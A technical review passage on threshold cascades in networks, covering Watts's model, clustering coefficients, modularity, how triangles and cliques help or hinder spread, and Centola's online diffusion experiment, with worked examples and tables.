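# Clustering, Community Structure and Optimal Modularity in Threshold Cascades

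## Threshold cascades, clustering and communities

In a threshold cascade, activation spreads through a network as each node switches on once a large enough share of its neighbours has done so, and then stays on. A node may represent a person who takes up a fashion when enough friends have, a bank that fails when enough neighbouring banks have, or a station in a power grid. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gave the model the form that most later work uses. Watts wanted to explain why large systems absorb small shocks for long periods and then undergo a large cascade after a shock that looked no different.

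The outcome of a threshold cascade depends on the nodes' thresholds and on how the network is wired. Clustering and community structure both affect whether several active nodes share a neighbour. Clustering is the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other, forming triangles. Community structure is the division of a network into groups with more links inside them than between them. Triangles can help or hinder a cascade, and an intermediate degree of division can let a cascade cover the whole network from the fewest starting nodes. Splitting a system such as a power grid or a population of AI agents into modules may therefore contain a failure or give it a place to build up.

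### The threshold rule, worked by hand

A node has a degree k, the number of its neighbours, and a threshold θ between 0 and 1. It activates when more than θk of its neighbours are active, and then stays active. The nodes active at the start are called seeds. Because nodes never deactivate, the order in which they update doesn't affect the final set of active nodes. The rule depends on the fraction of neighbours that are active, so a node with many neighbours is hard to activate. In *Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks*, McSweeney (2015) notes that four adopters among five friends sway a person more than six among fifty.

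Watts lets a node activate when the active share of its neighbours equals the threshold, while *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) requires the share to exceed it. *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion* (Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues, 2014) uses a strict inequality in its written rule, but the sums in its analysis start at θk rounded up to a whole number, which counts a tie as an activation. With the paper's θ of 0.4, a node of degree 20 needs nine active neighbours under the written rule and eight in the calculation. This small difference matters when reproducing a critical value.

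An example network has eight nodes, A to H. A, B, C and D form one group, with links A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D and C–D. E, F, G and H form its mirror image, with links E–F, E–G, F–G, F–H and G–H. A single link, D–E, joins the groups. A and H have two neighbours each and the other six nodes have three, so no tie can arise at the thresholds below.

Suppose every node has threshold θ = 0.3 and A is the seed. B and C each have one active neighbour out of three, a share of 0.33, so both activate. D then has two active neighbours out of three and activates too. E has one active neighbour out of three, D, which is enough for the cascade to cross the bridge. F and G activate next, followed by H, so all eight nodes end up active.

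If θ rises to 0.4, a node with three neighbours needs two active ones, while a node with two neighbours still needs one. A cascade seeded at A does not spread, because B and C each have only one active neighbour out of three. Seeding B instead activates A, since one of A's two neighbours is now active. C then activates because A and B are active, and D activates because B and C are active. E stays inactive because D is its only active neighbour, so the cascade fills one group and stops at the boundary.

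### What a second active neighbour adds

The response function F_m gives the probability that a node activates when m of its neighbours are active. It is the clearest way to distinguish threshold contagion from the spread of disease.

In simple contagion every contact with an active neighbour has its own independent chance p of passing the activation on. The node stays inactive only if all m contacts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^m, so F_m = 1 − (1 − p)^m. In threshold contagion with a fixed θ, F_m is a step: 0 as long as m is at most θk, and 1 beyond that. For a node with six neighbours the two look like this:

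| Active neighbours m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple contagion, p = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Threshold contagion, θ = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under simple contagion each further active neighbour adds a little less than the one before, whereas under the threshold rule the first two add nothing and the third activates the node. As Watts points out, the effect of one active neighbour then depends on the state of the others. When thresholds vary from node to node, F_m becomes the share of nodes whose threshold lies below m/k, and it can take any value between 0 and 1 even though each node behaves deterministically.

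Complex contagion is the wider class in which several active neighbours together are more likely to activate a node than the same number of independent contacts would be. For two neighbours, this means F_2 > 1 − (1 − F_1)². The term is used more loosely in the literature. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) applies it to costly or risky behaviour, which people adopt only after reinforcement from several contacts. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) calls a contagion complex whenever the chance per exposure changes with the number of exposures, even if it falls, as with a rumour that is less fun to pass on once many people know it.

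A threshold rule also reduces to simple contagion with p = 1 if θk is below 1 for every node, because a single active neighbour is then always enough. The eight-node run at θ = 0.3 was an example. The triangle A–B–C affected the result only in the run at θ = 0.4, where some nodes needed more than one active neighbour.

### Cascade probability, cascade size and the number of seeds

In the eight-node network at θ = 0.4, seeding B, C, F or G alone leads to four active nodes, while seeding A, D, E or H activates no other nodes. A random seed therefore has a one-in-two chance of starting a cascade, and any cascade covers half the network. The average over all eight runs is 2.5 active nodes, although each run ends with either one or four.

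A global cascade activates a non-vanishing share of a very large network. Researchers distinguish the cascade probability, which is the chance that a random seed starts a global cascade, from the cascade size, which is the share of nodes active at the end. The two can differ greatly. Near the highest mean degree at which global cascades still occur, Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes and saw one global cascade, which activated the entire network. He explains this in two stages. A single seed can at first activate only vulnerable nodes, those for which one active neighbour is enough. If the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that spans the network, and the seed lies in it or next to it, the cascade fills that cluster. By then many of the remaining nodes have several active neighbours, so they activate too.

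The number of seeds matters as much as the thresholds. Theorists often seed a small fraction ρ0 of all nodes because this makes the mathematics easier. In a network of 100,000 nodes, a fraction of only 0.001 is 100 seeds, each a separate chance to start a cascade. McSweeney observes that where global cascades are possible, the chance that all 100 seeds fail is practically zero, whereas a single seed may well land in a bad spot and die out. Studies that report near-certain cascades from a tiny ρ0 therefore don't show that a single seed is likely to start one.

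A larger seed fraction also changes the mechanism, since some nodes then have two or more seeds as neighbours. *Complex Contagions and hybrid phase transitions in unclustered and clustered random networks* (2015) shows that in random networks a cascade from a vanishing seed fraction requires a spanning cluster of vulnerable nodes, while a large enough ρ0 can cause a sudden jump in cascade size without one. Nematzadeh and colleagues work in this second regime. At θ = 0.4 and a mean degree of 20, one seed activates almost no other nodes, so they ask what fraction of seeds is enough for a large cascade.

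### Measuring triangles and communities

The clustering coefficient C is the share of connected triples that close into triangles, where a connected triple is a node together with two of its neighbours:

C = 3 × (number of triangles) / (number of connected triples)

The factor 3 is there because each triangle contains three triples, one centred on each corner. The eight-node network has four triangles (ABC, BCD, EFG and FGH). A node of degree k is the centre of k(k − 1)/2 triples, and summing over all eight nodes gives 20, so C = (3 × 4)/20 = 0.6.

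Modularity Q measures how well a given division into groups captures the links. It takes the share of links that fall inside groups and subtracts the share that would fall there by chance if every node kept its degree and the links were otherwise random. With M links in total, L_c of them inside group c, and d_c the sum of the degrees in group c:

Q = Σ_c [ L_c/M − (d_c/2M)² ]

The second term is the chance that both ends of a random link land in group c. For two equal communities the formula reduces to something much simpler. Let μ, the mixing parameter, be the share of links that run between the communities. The links inside then make up a share 1 − μ of the total. Each community holds half of all link ends, so d_c/2M = 1/2 and the chance term is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Hence

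Q = (1 − μ) − 1/2 = 1/2 − μ

Complete separation (μ = 0) gives Q = 1/2, and links placed without regard to the division (μ = 1/2) give Q = 0. In the eight-node network, one of the eleven links crosses the division, so μ ≈ 0.09 and Q ≈ 0.41.

Most work on communities and cascades uses a stochastic block model, a random network in which the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. Nematzadeh and colleagues use a similar model. They split the nodes evenly between two communities, place (1 − μ)M links at random within the communities and μM at random between them, and vary μ.

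Two constructions show that triangles and communities are separate properties, although they often occur together in social networks.

The first is a ring lattice, in which nodes sit on a circle and each links to the two nearest on either side. Every node is the centre of six triples and there is one triangle per node, so C = 3/6 = 0.5 at any size. Yet the ring has no distinct communities, because every position on it looks the same. Modularity alone can mislead here. Splitting a ring of 1,000 nodes into two opposite halves leaves only 6 of its 2,000 links between them, which gives Q = 0.497, and every other pair of opposite halves gives the same score. A high Q means that the proposed groups have few links between them, but it doesn't establish whether the network has any boundary of its own.

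The second construction is a large sparse block model. With N nodes, mean degree z and two equal communities, two neighbours of the same node are linked with a probability that shrinks as N grows. Averaging over the cases in which they share a community or do not gives

C ≈ (2z/N)(1 − μ)[(1 − μ)² + 3μ²]

The main network of Nematzadeh and colleagues has N = 131,056 and z = 20. At μ = 0.01 it has two sharply separate communities (Q = 0.49) but almost no triangles, with a clustering coefficient of about 0.0003. Strong communities come with many triangles only when the network is dense. In a version with 1,024 nodes and mean degree 200, they measured clustering coefficients of 0.38 at μ = 0.01 and 0.226 at μ = 0.23, and the formula gives the same values.

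### The tree approximation and Watts's condition

Nearly all the mathematics of cascades assumes that the network around any node looks like a tree, with the node at the top, its neighbours one level down, their other neighbours below them, and no links across. In a tree, the branches below a node do not influence one another, so their probabilities can be multiplied. Large random networks with few links per node look like this around any node because short loops are very rare.

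Theorists use the tree in two directions. To find the probability that one seed succeeds, they place the seed at the top and follow the activations down as a branching process, checking whether it dies out. To find the cascade size from a seed fraction ρ0, they place an ordinary node at the top and work up from far below. At each level they compute the probability that a node is active from the probabilities one level down, and they repeat this until the values converge.

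The first direction yields Watts's condition. Suppose every node has z neighbours, and follow a cascade from one seed. A node that has just activated did so through one link, which leaves z − 1 others. Each leads to a node with exactly one active neighbour, and that node activates with probability F_1. On average the newly active node activates (z − 1)F_1 more, and the cascade can keep growing only if that number is above one:

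F_1 > 1/(z − 1)

For a global cascade, more than a quarter of the nodes must respond to a single active neighbour when each node has five neighbours, and about one in nineteen must do so when each has twenty. If all nodes share the same threshold, F_1 is either 0 or 1, and for three or more neighbours the condition becomes θ < 1/z. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, compares this with the matching condition for epidemics. On networks whose nodes have similar degrees, an infection spreads globally when its rate is above one over the mean degree, while a threshold cascade can do so when the threshold is below that value. More links therefore always help an epidemic, but a threshold cascade needs enough links to spread along and few enough that one active neighbour can still activate a node. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of complex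 networks*, describe a window of mean degrees outside which global cascades are impossible.

Meeting the condition makes a global cascade possible but not certain. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012) states that a random seed has a positive probability of starting a global cascade above the critical point and zero probability below it. On the tree, this probability can be calculated from u, the chance that a given link out of an active node does not lead to a global cascade. Either the node at the far end does not activate, or it does and all of its z − 1 onward links fail in the same way, so u = 1 − F_1 + F_1·u^(z−1). A seed has z links, so it starts a global cascade with probability 1 − u^z. For z = 5, this is about 12% when F_1 is 0.26, just above the critical point, and about 47% when F_1 is 0.30.

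When degrees vary, the average must account for a random link being more likely to lead to a well-connected node. In *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026) write the general condition as κ > 1, where κ = (1/z) Σ_k k(k − 1) p_k F(1/k), z is the mean degree, p_k is the share of nodes with degree k, and F(1/k) is the share of thresholds no greater than 1/k. They, too, stress that κ determines neither the probability of a cascade nor its final size.

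The tree picture is exact only for infinite networks without short loops. Simulations in Whitney's *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) produced global cascades well inside the region where the theory allows none. Two activated nodes sometimes share a neighbour that neither could activate alone, and activating it together lets the cascade spread from one vulnerable cluster to the next. McSweeney also found more global cascades than the theory predicts, in networks of 10,000 nodes. On the larger networks used by Nematzadeh and colleagues, the tree calculation agreed closely with simulation, but a cruder mean-field calculation, which replaces each neighbour's state with the average for its community, overestimated how often cascades became global.

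Triangles violate the tree assumption in networks of any size, because two nodes on the same level can influence each other before either acts on the node above. Hackett and colleagues correct for this by treating such a pair as one unit with three possible outcomes: neither node is active, one is active, or both are.

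## How triangles and cliques change a threshold cascade

In the eight-node run seeded at B, the triangle A–B–C gave C the second active neighbour it needed at θ = 0.4. But the link between A and C joined two of B's neighbours, so it did not carry the activation to any node beyond them.

Every triangle uses up a link that could have led to a new node, but it can also give a node a second active neighbour while most of the network is still inactive. Clustering enlarges a cascade when the extra reinforcement outweighs the lost reach. Hackett and colleagues found a criterion for when this happens, based on F_1, F_2 and the number of neighbours.

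Testing this requires a random network with an adjustable number of triangles, since ordinary sparse random networks have almost none. Newman and Miller independently proposed one in 2009. Each node receives s single link ends and t triangle corners, so its degree is k = s + 2t. The procedure joins the link ends at random in pairs and the corners at random in threes. Clustering stays above zero however large the network grows. Two triangles in a large network almost never share more than one node, so the network still looks like a tree if each triangle counts as one branching point.

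### Counting the onward links

Suppose every node has z neighbours and one node has just become active. Take two of its inactive neighbours and count the links that can spread the activation from newly active nodes to nodes outside this group.

If the two neighbours have no link to each other, each has z − 1 links besides the one to the first node and activates with probability F_1, so the expected number of onward links is 2F_1(z − 1).

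If the two neighbours do have a link to each other, the three nodes form a triangle and each neighbour has only z − 2 onward links. In return, one neighbour can now help to activate the other. Onward links arise in three cases:

| What the two neighbours do | Probability | Onward links |
|---|---|---|
| Both respond to the first node alone | F_1² | 2(z − 2) |
| One responds alone, and the other once it has two active neighbours | 2F_1(F_2 − F_1) | 2(z − 2) |
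| One responds alone, and the other stays inactive | 2F_1(1 − F_2) | z − 2 |

The term F_2 − F_1 is the share of nodes for which one active neighbour is too few and two are enough. Multiplying each probability by its number of onward links and adding the results gives

2F_1(z − 2)(F_2 − F_1 + 1)

The triangle therefore does better than the open pair when (z − 2)(F_2 − F_1 + 1) > z − 1, which rearranges to F_2 − F_1 > 1/(z − 2).

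The comparison matters most at the critical point, where a network without triangles can only just sustain a cascade. Watts's condition puts that point at F_1 = 1/(z − 1). Substituting this value gives the criterion:

F_2 > (2z − 3) / ((z − 2)(z − 1))

Adding triangles to a network at the critical point makes global cascades possible if F_2 is above this value and impossible if F_2 is below it.

Hackett and colleagues reach the same result from the full level-by-level equations. In their network, a share g of the nodes each belong to one triangle and the rest belong to none. The condition for global cascades becomes F_1(z² − z) − z + gS > 0, where S collects every term that the triangles introduce. With g = 0 this is Watts's condition again. At the critical point of Watts's condition the other terms cancel, so global cascades are possible when S is positive. S then simplifies to 2((z − 2)/(z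 − 1))² times the difference between F_2 and the bar.

At the critical point, one active neighbour activates a share F_1 = 1/(z − 1) of nodes. For triangles to help the cascade, a second active neighbour has to activate a further 1/(z − 2), which is slightly more. Under simple contagion it adds only (z − 2)/(z − 1)², which is always less than required, so triangles hinder simple contagion at every z above 2. Contagion is complex when two active neighbours together activate more than 1 − (1 − F_1)², the share expected if they acted independently. This value is also below what triangles require, so they can hinder a complex contagion too, if the second neighbour adds only a little more than it would under independence.

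### Where triangles help and where they hinder

With z = 5, the critical F_1 is 1/4, and triangles help a cascade spread only if F_2 exceeds 7/12, or 0.583. Simple contagion with p = 1/4 has F_2 = 1 − (3/4)² = 0.44, so triangles hinder it. For the threshold model, Hackett and colleagues draw thresholds from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ = 0.1. A mean threshold of about 0.267 gives F_1 = 1/4 and F_2 of about 0.91, so triangles help. On average, the open pair yields 2.00 onward links, while the triangle yields 1.78 under simple contagion and 2.49 under the threshold rule.

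The same calculation for other degrees gives the following values at the critical point:

| z | F_1 | Bar for F_2 | F_2, simple contagion | F_2, Gaussian thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

At z = 3 the probability would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible. A node with three neighbours that sits in a triangle has only one link leading out of the triangle. Even if activating one neighbour always activated the other, the two together would have only two onward links, the same number as a single node has in a network without triangles. Triangles must therefore hinder a cascade at z = 3, whatever the thresholds are.

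For Gaussian thresholds with σ = 0.1, Hackett and colleagues find that triangles hinder cascades at z up to 3, help them from 4 to 28 and hinder them again from 29. At z = 28, F_2 is 0.0765, just above the 0.0755 needed for triangles to help. At z = 29, it is 0.0724, just below the 0.0728 needed.

Triangles stop helping at high z because a second active neighbour raises the active share by only 1/z. At z = 5 that step is 0.2, or two standard deviations of the thresholds, and a large share of nodes have thresholds within it. At z = 29 the step is 0.034, about a third of a standard deviation, and few nodes do. The upper limit on z therefore depends on how much the thresholds vary. With σ halved to 0.05, the same calculation gives a limit of z = 68. Hackett and colleagues report qualitatively similar results for other values of σ.

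The upper limit is also less firm than the lower one because the criterion assumes that no node activates without an active neighbour. Gaussian thresholds violate this assumption because some of them fall below zero. At z = 5, about 0.4% of nodes activate on their own, which has little effect on the argument. At z = 29, about 1.6% do, so a node has nearly 0.5 active neighbours on average before any cascade begins, and the assumption of a vanishing seed fraction is doubtful.

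In these networks, triangles can extend a cascade from a lone seed only if some nodes respond to a single active neighbour. Every term in the count contains F_1, so if no node responds this way, the seed activates no other node, however many triangles surround it. This happens when all nodes have the same degree z and the same threshold above 1/z.

Hackett and colleagues tested the prediction on regular networks, in which every node has the same degree, with 100,000 nodes and 100 runs for each setting. They planted no seeds, so nodes with negative thresholds started the cascades. They varied the share of nodes that had as many triangles as their degree allowed, which is one at z = 3 and two at z = 5. At every mean threshold, more clustering gave smaller cascades at z = 3 and larger ones at z = 5. The equations matched the simulations closely. These published runs test only the lower limit,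 because both degrees are far below z = 29.

### How triangles can produce a false clustering effect

These tests use regular networks, in which every node has the same number of links, to remove a confound. When degrees vary, as they do in real networks, adding triangles can also change which nodes link to which, and that change affects the cascade too.

Degree correlation describes how the degrees of linked nodes are related. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Coevolution spreading in complex networks*, call a network assortative when well-connected nodes tend to link to each other and poorly connected nodes do the same, and disassortative when well-connected nodes tend to link to poorly connected ones. A network wired at random with only its node degrees fixed has neither tendency. Following a random link in it leads to a node of degree k with probability proportional to k times the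 share of nodes with that degree, whatever the degree of the node at the near end.

One of Hackett and colleagues' constructions shows how triangles break this rule. Suppose degrees follow a Poisson distribution with mean 3, and every node puts as many of its links into triangles as it can. Nodes of even degree then have no single links, and nodes of odd degree have exactly one. A node of degree 1 can't be part of a triangle, so its only link is a single link and must lead to another node of odd degree.

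About 15% of nodes have degree 1, and they make up 30% of the nodes that have a single link available. So 30% of the degree-1 nodes connect to each other, forming pairs cut off from the rest of the network, compared with only 5% without triangles. An isolated pair can't take part in a global cascade, so the triangle-rich network would have smaller cascades even if closed triples themselves had no effect. Part of the apparent effect of clustering on cascade size would therefore come from the isolated pairs.

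Hackett and colleagues met this problem when they studied site percolation on Poisson networks with mean degrees 3 and 5. In site percolation, each node is usable with a fixed probability, and the question is whether the usable nodes form a connected piece that spans the network. The critical probabilities were consistent with the view that triangles obstruct spreading, but Hackett and colleagues did not draw that conclusion from the Poisson networks because the construction had not preserved degree correlations. They turned instead to regular networks, where every node has the same degree z, so rearranging the links cannot create degree correlations. On those networks, the criterion shows that clustering obstructs percolation at every z above 2.

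This remedy leaves out hubs and poorly connected nodes, so the ranges above hold for networks in which every node has the same number of neighbours. Another way to avoid the confound allows degrees to vary. If all of every node's links belong to triangles, following a link still leads to a node with probability proportional to its degree, exactly as in the network without triangles. McSweeney's study of single seeds uses networks of this kind.

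### The chance that a single seed succeeds

The criterion concerns the point at which global cascades become possible. McSweeney studies what happens beyond that point, when a cascade from one random seed may spread or die out. In his networks, the number of triangles at a node follows a Poisson distribution, every link belongs to a triangle, and all nodes have the same threshold. A node activates when the active share of its neighbours is at least that threshold.

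The branching process again treats two linked neighbours as one unit, and an active node has one such pair in each of its triangles. A branch ends if neither member of the pair is active; otherwise the activation passes on to further pairs. The method needs two types because pairs with one active member and pairs with two produce different numbers of further pairs.

Let α be the share of nodes, among those reached along a link, that respond to one active neighbour, and let β be the share that need exactly two. Then one member of a pair ends up active with probability 2α(1 − α − β), and both do with probability α² + 2αβ. These are the same cases as in the counting argument. Let ε_1 be the average number of further triangles at a node that responds to one neighbour, and ε_2 the average at a node that needs two. Each member of the pair responds alone with probability α and then opens ε_1 further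 pairs. With probability αβ it needs two, its partner has already responded, and it opens ε_2. Global cascades are possible when the total exceeds one:

2α(ε_1 + βε_2) > 1

McSweeney calculates this for an average of three triangles per node, or a mean degree of 6. At a threshold of 0.19, nodes of degree 2 or 4 activate when one neighbour is active, and nodes of degree 6, 8 or 10 need two active neighbours. The first group contributes 0.30 to the total and the second contributes 0.71, so the total is 1.01 and global cascades are just possible. More than two thirds of the growth comes from nodes that would not have activated without the triangle. In a network with the same degrees but no triangles, the corresponding total is 0.50 and every cascade from a single seed dies out.

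At a threshold of 0.21, two active neighbours are no longer enough to activate a node of degree 10, and the formula gives 0.745. The paper reports 0.983, which doesn't follow from its formula, but global cascades are impossible either way because both values are below one.

So triangles raise the highest threshold at which a single seed can succeed from 1/6 to 1/5. Solving the equations for the cascade probability shows how the gap develops as the threshold rises:

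| Threshold | All links in triangles | No triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.15 | 84% | 78% |
| 0.19 | 3% | 0 |
| 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

Between 1/6 and 1/5, global cascades are therefore possible only with triangles, and even then they are rare. McSweeney notes that Ikeda, Hasegawa and Nemoto had already found this kind of window in a 2010 study of cascades on clustered networks.

Nodes that need two active neighbours are so useful to the cascade because there are many of them and they have higher degrees than nodes that need only one. When all nodes have the same threshold, those that are harder to activate have more neighbours, so they open more new branches once active. In the example, nodes that need one active neighbour can pass the activation to at most one further triangle, while those that need two can pass it to between two and four.

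These nodes also change the shape of the curves. Because all degrees in these networks are even, the cascade probability without triangles changes only at thresholds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, where nodes of another degree start to respond to a single active neighbour. With triangles, it also changes at 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7, where nodes of another degree start to respond to two active neighbours.

At low thresholds the advantage of clustering disappears, and in sparse networks it reverses. When one active neighbour is enough to activate any node, a seed fails only if it lies outside the network's largest connected component. A second active neighbour adds nothing, so triangles only hinder the cascade. With an average of one triangle per node, or a mean degree of 2, a seed succeeds with probability 55% in the clustered network and 63% in the unclustered one. In the clustered network, the activation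 often stops in a triangle whose other two members belong to no further triangle. In the unclustered network, every node the activation reaches has an even degree, so it has at least one other link through which the activation can continue. At a mean degree of 6 the difference is negligible, with seeds succeeding about 95% of the time in both networks.

McSweeney compared the equations with 200 simulated seeds per setting, on networks averaging one, two, three and eight triangles per node. Agreement was not always close, because finite networks contain additional short loops. According to the published abstract, clustering impedes cascades when the average degree is low and makes them likelier when it is high. The densest network has a mean degree of 16, so the simulations don't reach the range in which Hackett and colleagues expect triangles to hinder cascades again.

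The reversal at low degree does not seem to depend on this construction. *Clustering determines the dynamics of complex contagions in multiplex networks* also reports it in networks with several kinds of link, such as friendship and work. In these networks, clustering lowers the probability and size of global cascades when the average degree is small, and facilitates them beyond a certain degree. Coupechoux and Lelarge study a random network with tunable degrees and clustering, and derive separate conditions for a global cascade under a threshold rule and under simple contagion.

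### From triangles to cliques

Networks built from triangles that share no links can't be very clustered. A node with k links can belong to at most k/2 such triangles, but it has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of neighbours. If every node has k links, the clustering coefficient is therefore at most 1/(k − 1), which is 0.2 for six links and about 0.05 for twenty. Matching the clustering of many social networks requires triangles that share links, and the simplest way to get them is to use cliques, groups in which every node is linked to every other.

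In a clique, reinforcement can build up over several steps. Suppose one member of a 4-clique is active, and the other three need one, two and three active neighbours respectively. They activate in that order, because each activation gives the remaining members another active neighbour. A 4-clique also limits a cascade's reach more than a triangle does, because three of each member's links stay inside the group instead of two. When most of its members' links are inside, a clique resists cascades from outside because few links can carry them in.

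The table extends the counting argument to 4-cliques. It compares networks in which every node has six neighbours, arranged as six single links, three triangles or two 4-cliques. The thresholds are again Gaussian with σ = 0.1, and the calculation ignores the few nodes that would activate without any active neighbours. The table gives the smallest contact probability p that allows global cascades under simple contagion, and the largest mean threshold that allows them under threshold contagion.

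| Six links arranged as | Clustering coefficient | Simple contagion: smallest p | Threshold contagion: largest mean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six single links | 0 | 0.200 | 0.251 |
| Three triangles | 0.2 | 0.214 | 0.267 |
| Two 4-cliques | 0.4 | 0.238 | 0.276 |

Larger cliques hinder simple contagion more but also help threshold contagion more. Moving from triangles to 4-cliques hinders simple contagion more than moving from no triangles to triangles, but it helps threshold contagion less. By the time two members of a clique are active, most of the others have already responded, so a third active member activates few more. Increasing the clustering coefficient from 0 to 0.4 raises the largest mean threshold that still allows a cascade by only 0.025, a quarter of the standard deviation of the thresholds.

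Cliques make the general calculation much harder because their members can influence one another in many possible orders. Hackett and Gleeson (2012), in *Cascades on clique-based graphs*, solved it for networks in which each node has k links and belongs to one clique of c members, so that c − 1 of its links stay inside the clique and k − c + 1 lead out. They place one member at the top and update the remaining c − 1 in rounds. In the first round, a member activates if its outside neighbours alone are enough. In each later round, a member that is still inactive activates with the probability that the current number of active members is enough, given that the smaller number in the previous round was not. The rounds stop when no more members can activate. The number of possible sequences doubles with each additional active member, so they restricted their numerical work to cliques of at most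 four.

The tests use Poisson degrees with mean 3. Clustering here means the average, over all nodes, of the share of a node's neighbour pairs that are linked, which differs from the coefficient C. In bond percolation, each link works with a fixed probability, and the critical point matches that of simple contagion. The critical probability rises from 0.333 without cliques to 0.349 at a clustering of 0.31 and 0.423 at 0.35.

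The last jump is far too big to be explained by such a small change in clustering. In the most clustered network, every node of degree 3 or more belongs to a 4-clique. A node with exactly three links has all three inside its clique, so it can't pass a cascade out of the clique. Nodes of degree 1 and 2 are outside the cliques and connect through the remaining outside links. This arrangement changes both clique size and degree correlations, so these thresholds can't isolate the effect of clustering.

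Hackett and Gleeson compared threshold cascades on million-node networks with clustering of 0 and 0.31, using Gaussian thresholds with σ = 0.1. Cascades were larger on the unclustered network at every mean threshold. This agrees with the finding that triangles hinder cascades on regular networks with z = 3, although the varying degrees in their networks may contribute to the difference.

They then counted each active neighbour inside the clique as 1.3 neighbours and each one outside as 0.85, to represent people who give more weight to their own group. At mean thresholds of about 0.26 and above, the result reversed and the clustered network had the larger cascades. Some of this reversal may come from the change in total influence rather than from how cliques concentrate it. In the unclustered network, every neighbour is an outside neighbour and counts as 0.85, so all nodes become harder to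 activate. In the clustered network, a node with three links, two of them inside a triangle, has neighbours worth 3.45 in total instead of 3, so it becomes easier to activate. A cleaner test would rescale the weights so that each node's neighbours add up to its degree.

*A multi-type branching process method for modelling complex contagion on clustered networks* (Keating, Gleeson and O'Sullivan, 2021) extends McSweeney's two types to one type for every state a clique can be in. This avoids having to place one member of the clique at the top and enumerate the orders of activation below it. For a triangle, the states include one active and two inactive members, and one active, one inactive and one that was active earlier. A network of single links and triangles needs six types, and a 4-clique needs seven. A matrix records how many cliques of each type one clique produces on average in the next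 step. Global cascades are possible if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the long-run growth factor per step, exceeds one.

The matrix also gives the average size of the cascades that die out, and the same probabilities allow simulation without building a network. A hundred thousand runs took 44 seconds this way, compared with 203 seconds on networks of 10,000 nodes, and the results agreed closely. *A generating-function approach to modelling complex contagion on clustered networks* (2022) applies generating functions, which encode a whole probability distribution in one formula, to the same kind of branching process.

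Keating and colleagues avoid the degree-correlation problem by using regular networks with six neighbours per node, arranged as in the table above. However, their model replaces thresholds with a probability that each contact activates a node, which rises after every failed contact.

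## When adoption is partly random, clustering helps less

Triangles help a cascade only if a second active neighbour adds enough to a node's chance of activating. Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, studied how much it adds for real people by building the networks himself and placing people in them at random.

### Centola's experiment

Centola recruited 1,528 people from health websites. Each created an anonymous profile and was given a fixed set of "health buddies" as network neighbours. Participants could not contact their buddies, but they received an email when a buddy registered for an online health forum, the behaviour being studied. Only participants knew about the forum, so any encouragement to join came through the network.

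Centola randomly assigned participants to either a clustered lattice or a random network. He made each random network by rewiring a lattice, so that everyone kept the same number of buddies but those buddies were rarely linked to each other. Of the six matched pairs of networks, one had 98 people per network and three had 128, with six buddies per person. The other two had 144 people per network, with eight buddies per person. Every network started from a single random seed, and whenever someone registered, all of their buddies received an invitation. Each run lasted three weeks.

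On average, the behaviour reached 53.77% of the people in the clustered networks and 38.26% of those in the random ones. It also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks, at about one registration an hour compared with one every four hours. Both differences were statistically significant (P < 0.01).

A second invitation made people significantly more likely to register, and a third had a smaller effect. Further invitations had no significant effect, perhaps because few people received that many. People who get a second invitation have usually ignored the first, so they are probably less willing than average, and the estimate may understate the effect of reinforcement. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one invitation later returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

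Centola names two main limits. Registering for a forum is easy compared with dieting or getting vaccinated, and he expects more demanding behaviours to depend even more on clustering. The buddies were also strangers, so the experiment could not test how friendship or similarity would interact with the network's shape. The networks were also small, and six pairs are a small sample for a process this random.

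Each of the twelve networks started with a single seed, so no one had two active neighbours at the start. If everyone had needed two, no one would have registered, which means some people must have joined after one invitation. Clustering therefore helped in a setting where one contact was sometimes enough. The question is how often one contact can be enough before the advantage disappears.

### A model with two adoption chances

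Wan, Riedl and Lazer study this question in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*. In their model, each person counts the different active neighbours they have met. Each exposure leads to adoption with probability p1 while the count is below a reinforcement threshold i, and with a higher probability p2 once it reaches i. A person who adopts influences neighbours for T time steps, then stops influencing them but keeps the behaviour.

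The model is simple contagion when p1 = p2 and threshold contagion when p1 = 0 and p2 = 1. The second case counts as threshold contagion because everyone has the same number of neighbours, so i of them are always the same share. Adoption is partly random for values in between. For i = 2 and T = 1, the response function is F_1 = p1 and F_2 = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

Wan and colleagues compare ring lattices with random networks, which they make by repeatedly swapping the ends of pairs of links in a lattice. Every node in both kinds of network has k neighbours. They start each run with i seeds, one random node and i − 1 of its neighbours, and run each setting 100 times on each kind of network.

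### Reach and reinforcement with six neighbours

When k = 6 and i = 2, two linked seeds each have five links besides the one they share, so ten links lead out of the pair in either network.

| First step, k = 6, two linked seeds | Random network | Ring lattice |
|---|---|---|
| People with one seed as a neighbour | 10 | 2 |
| People with both seeds as neighbours | 0 | 4 |
| People reached | 10 | 6 |
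| Expected adopters, T = 1 | 10·p1 | 6·p1 + 4(1 − p1)·p2 |

The random network's ten links lead to ten different people. The lattice, with the seeds side by side on the ring, reaches only six, but four of them hear from both seeds. With three seeds and i = 3, the random network reaches 14 people and the lattice again reaches six.

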